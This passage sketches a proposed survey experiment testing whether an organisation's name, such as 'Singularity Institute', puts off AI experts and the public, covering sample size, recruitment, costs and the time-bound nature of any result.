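Recruiting the researchers would be the hard part. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reported on a survey of 120 AI experts. An experiment of that size, with 40 experts for each name, could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 40 percent stopping instead of 10 percent. But AI Impacts received 1,580 replies to its 2024 survey, twice as many as the experiment needs. At the same response rate of 10 percent, the experimenters would have to invite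 about 7,900 people. Experts are also willing to take part in this kind of study. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of four randomly chosen texts and then answered questions. Because the texts made different arguments, that study could not isolate the effect of a name.

The cost would be modest. Langer and colleagues paid each participant 67 pence for a four-minute study, and at that rate the public half would cost about £4,200. Paying each researcher $50, as AI Impacts offered in 2023, would add about $39,000.

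The results would apply only to present-day readers. In 2012 the word "Singularity" made people think of Kurzweil, but today it may make them think of Altman or Musk, so even a clear result could not show how many people the name turned away from the Singularity Institute.
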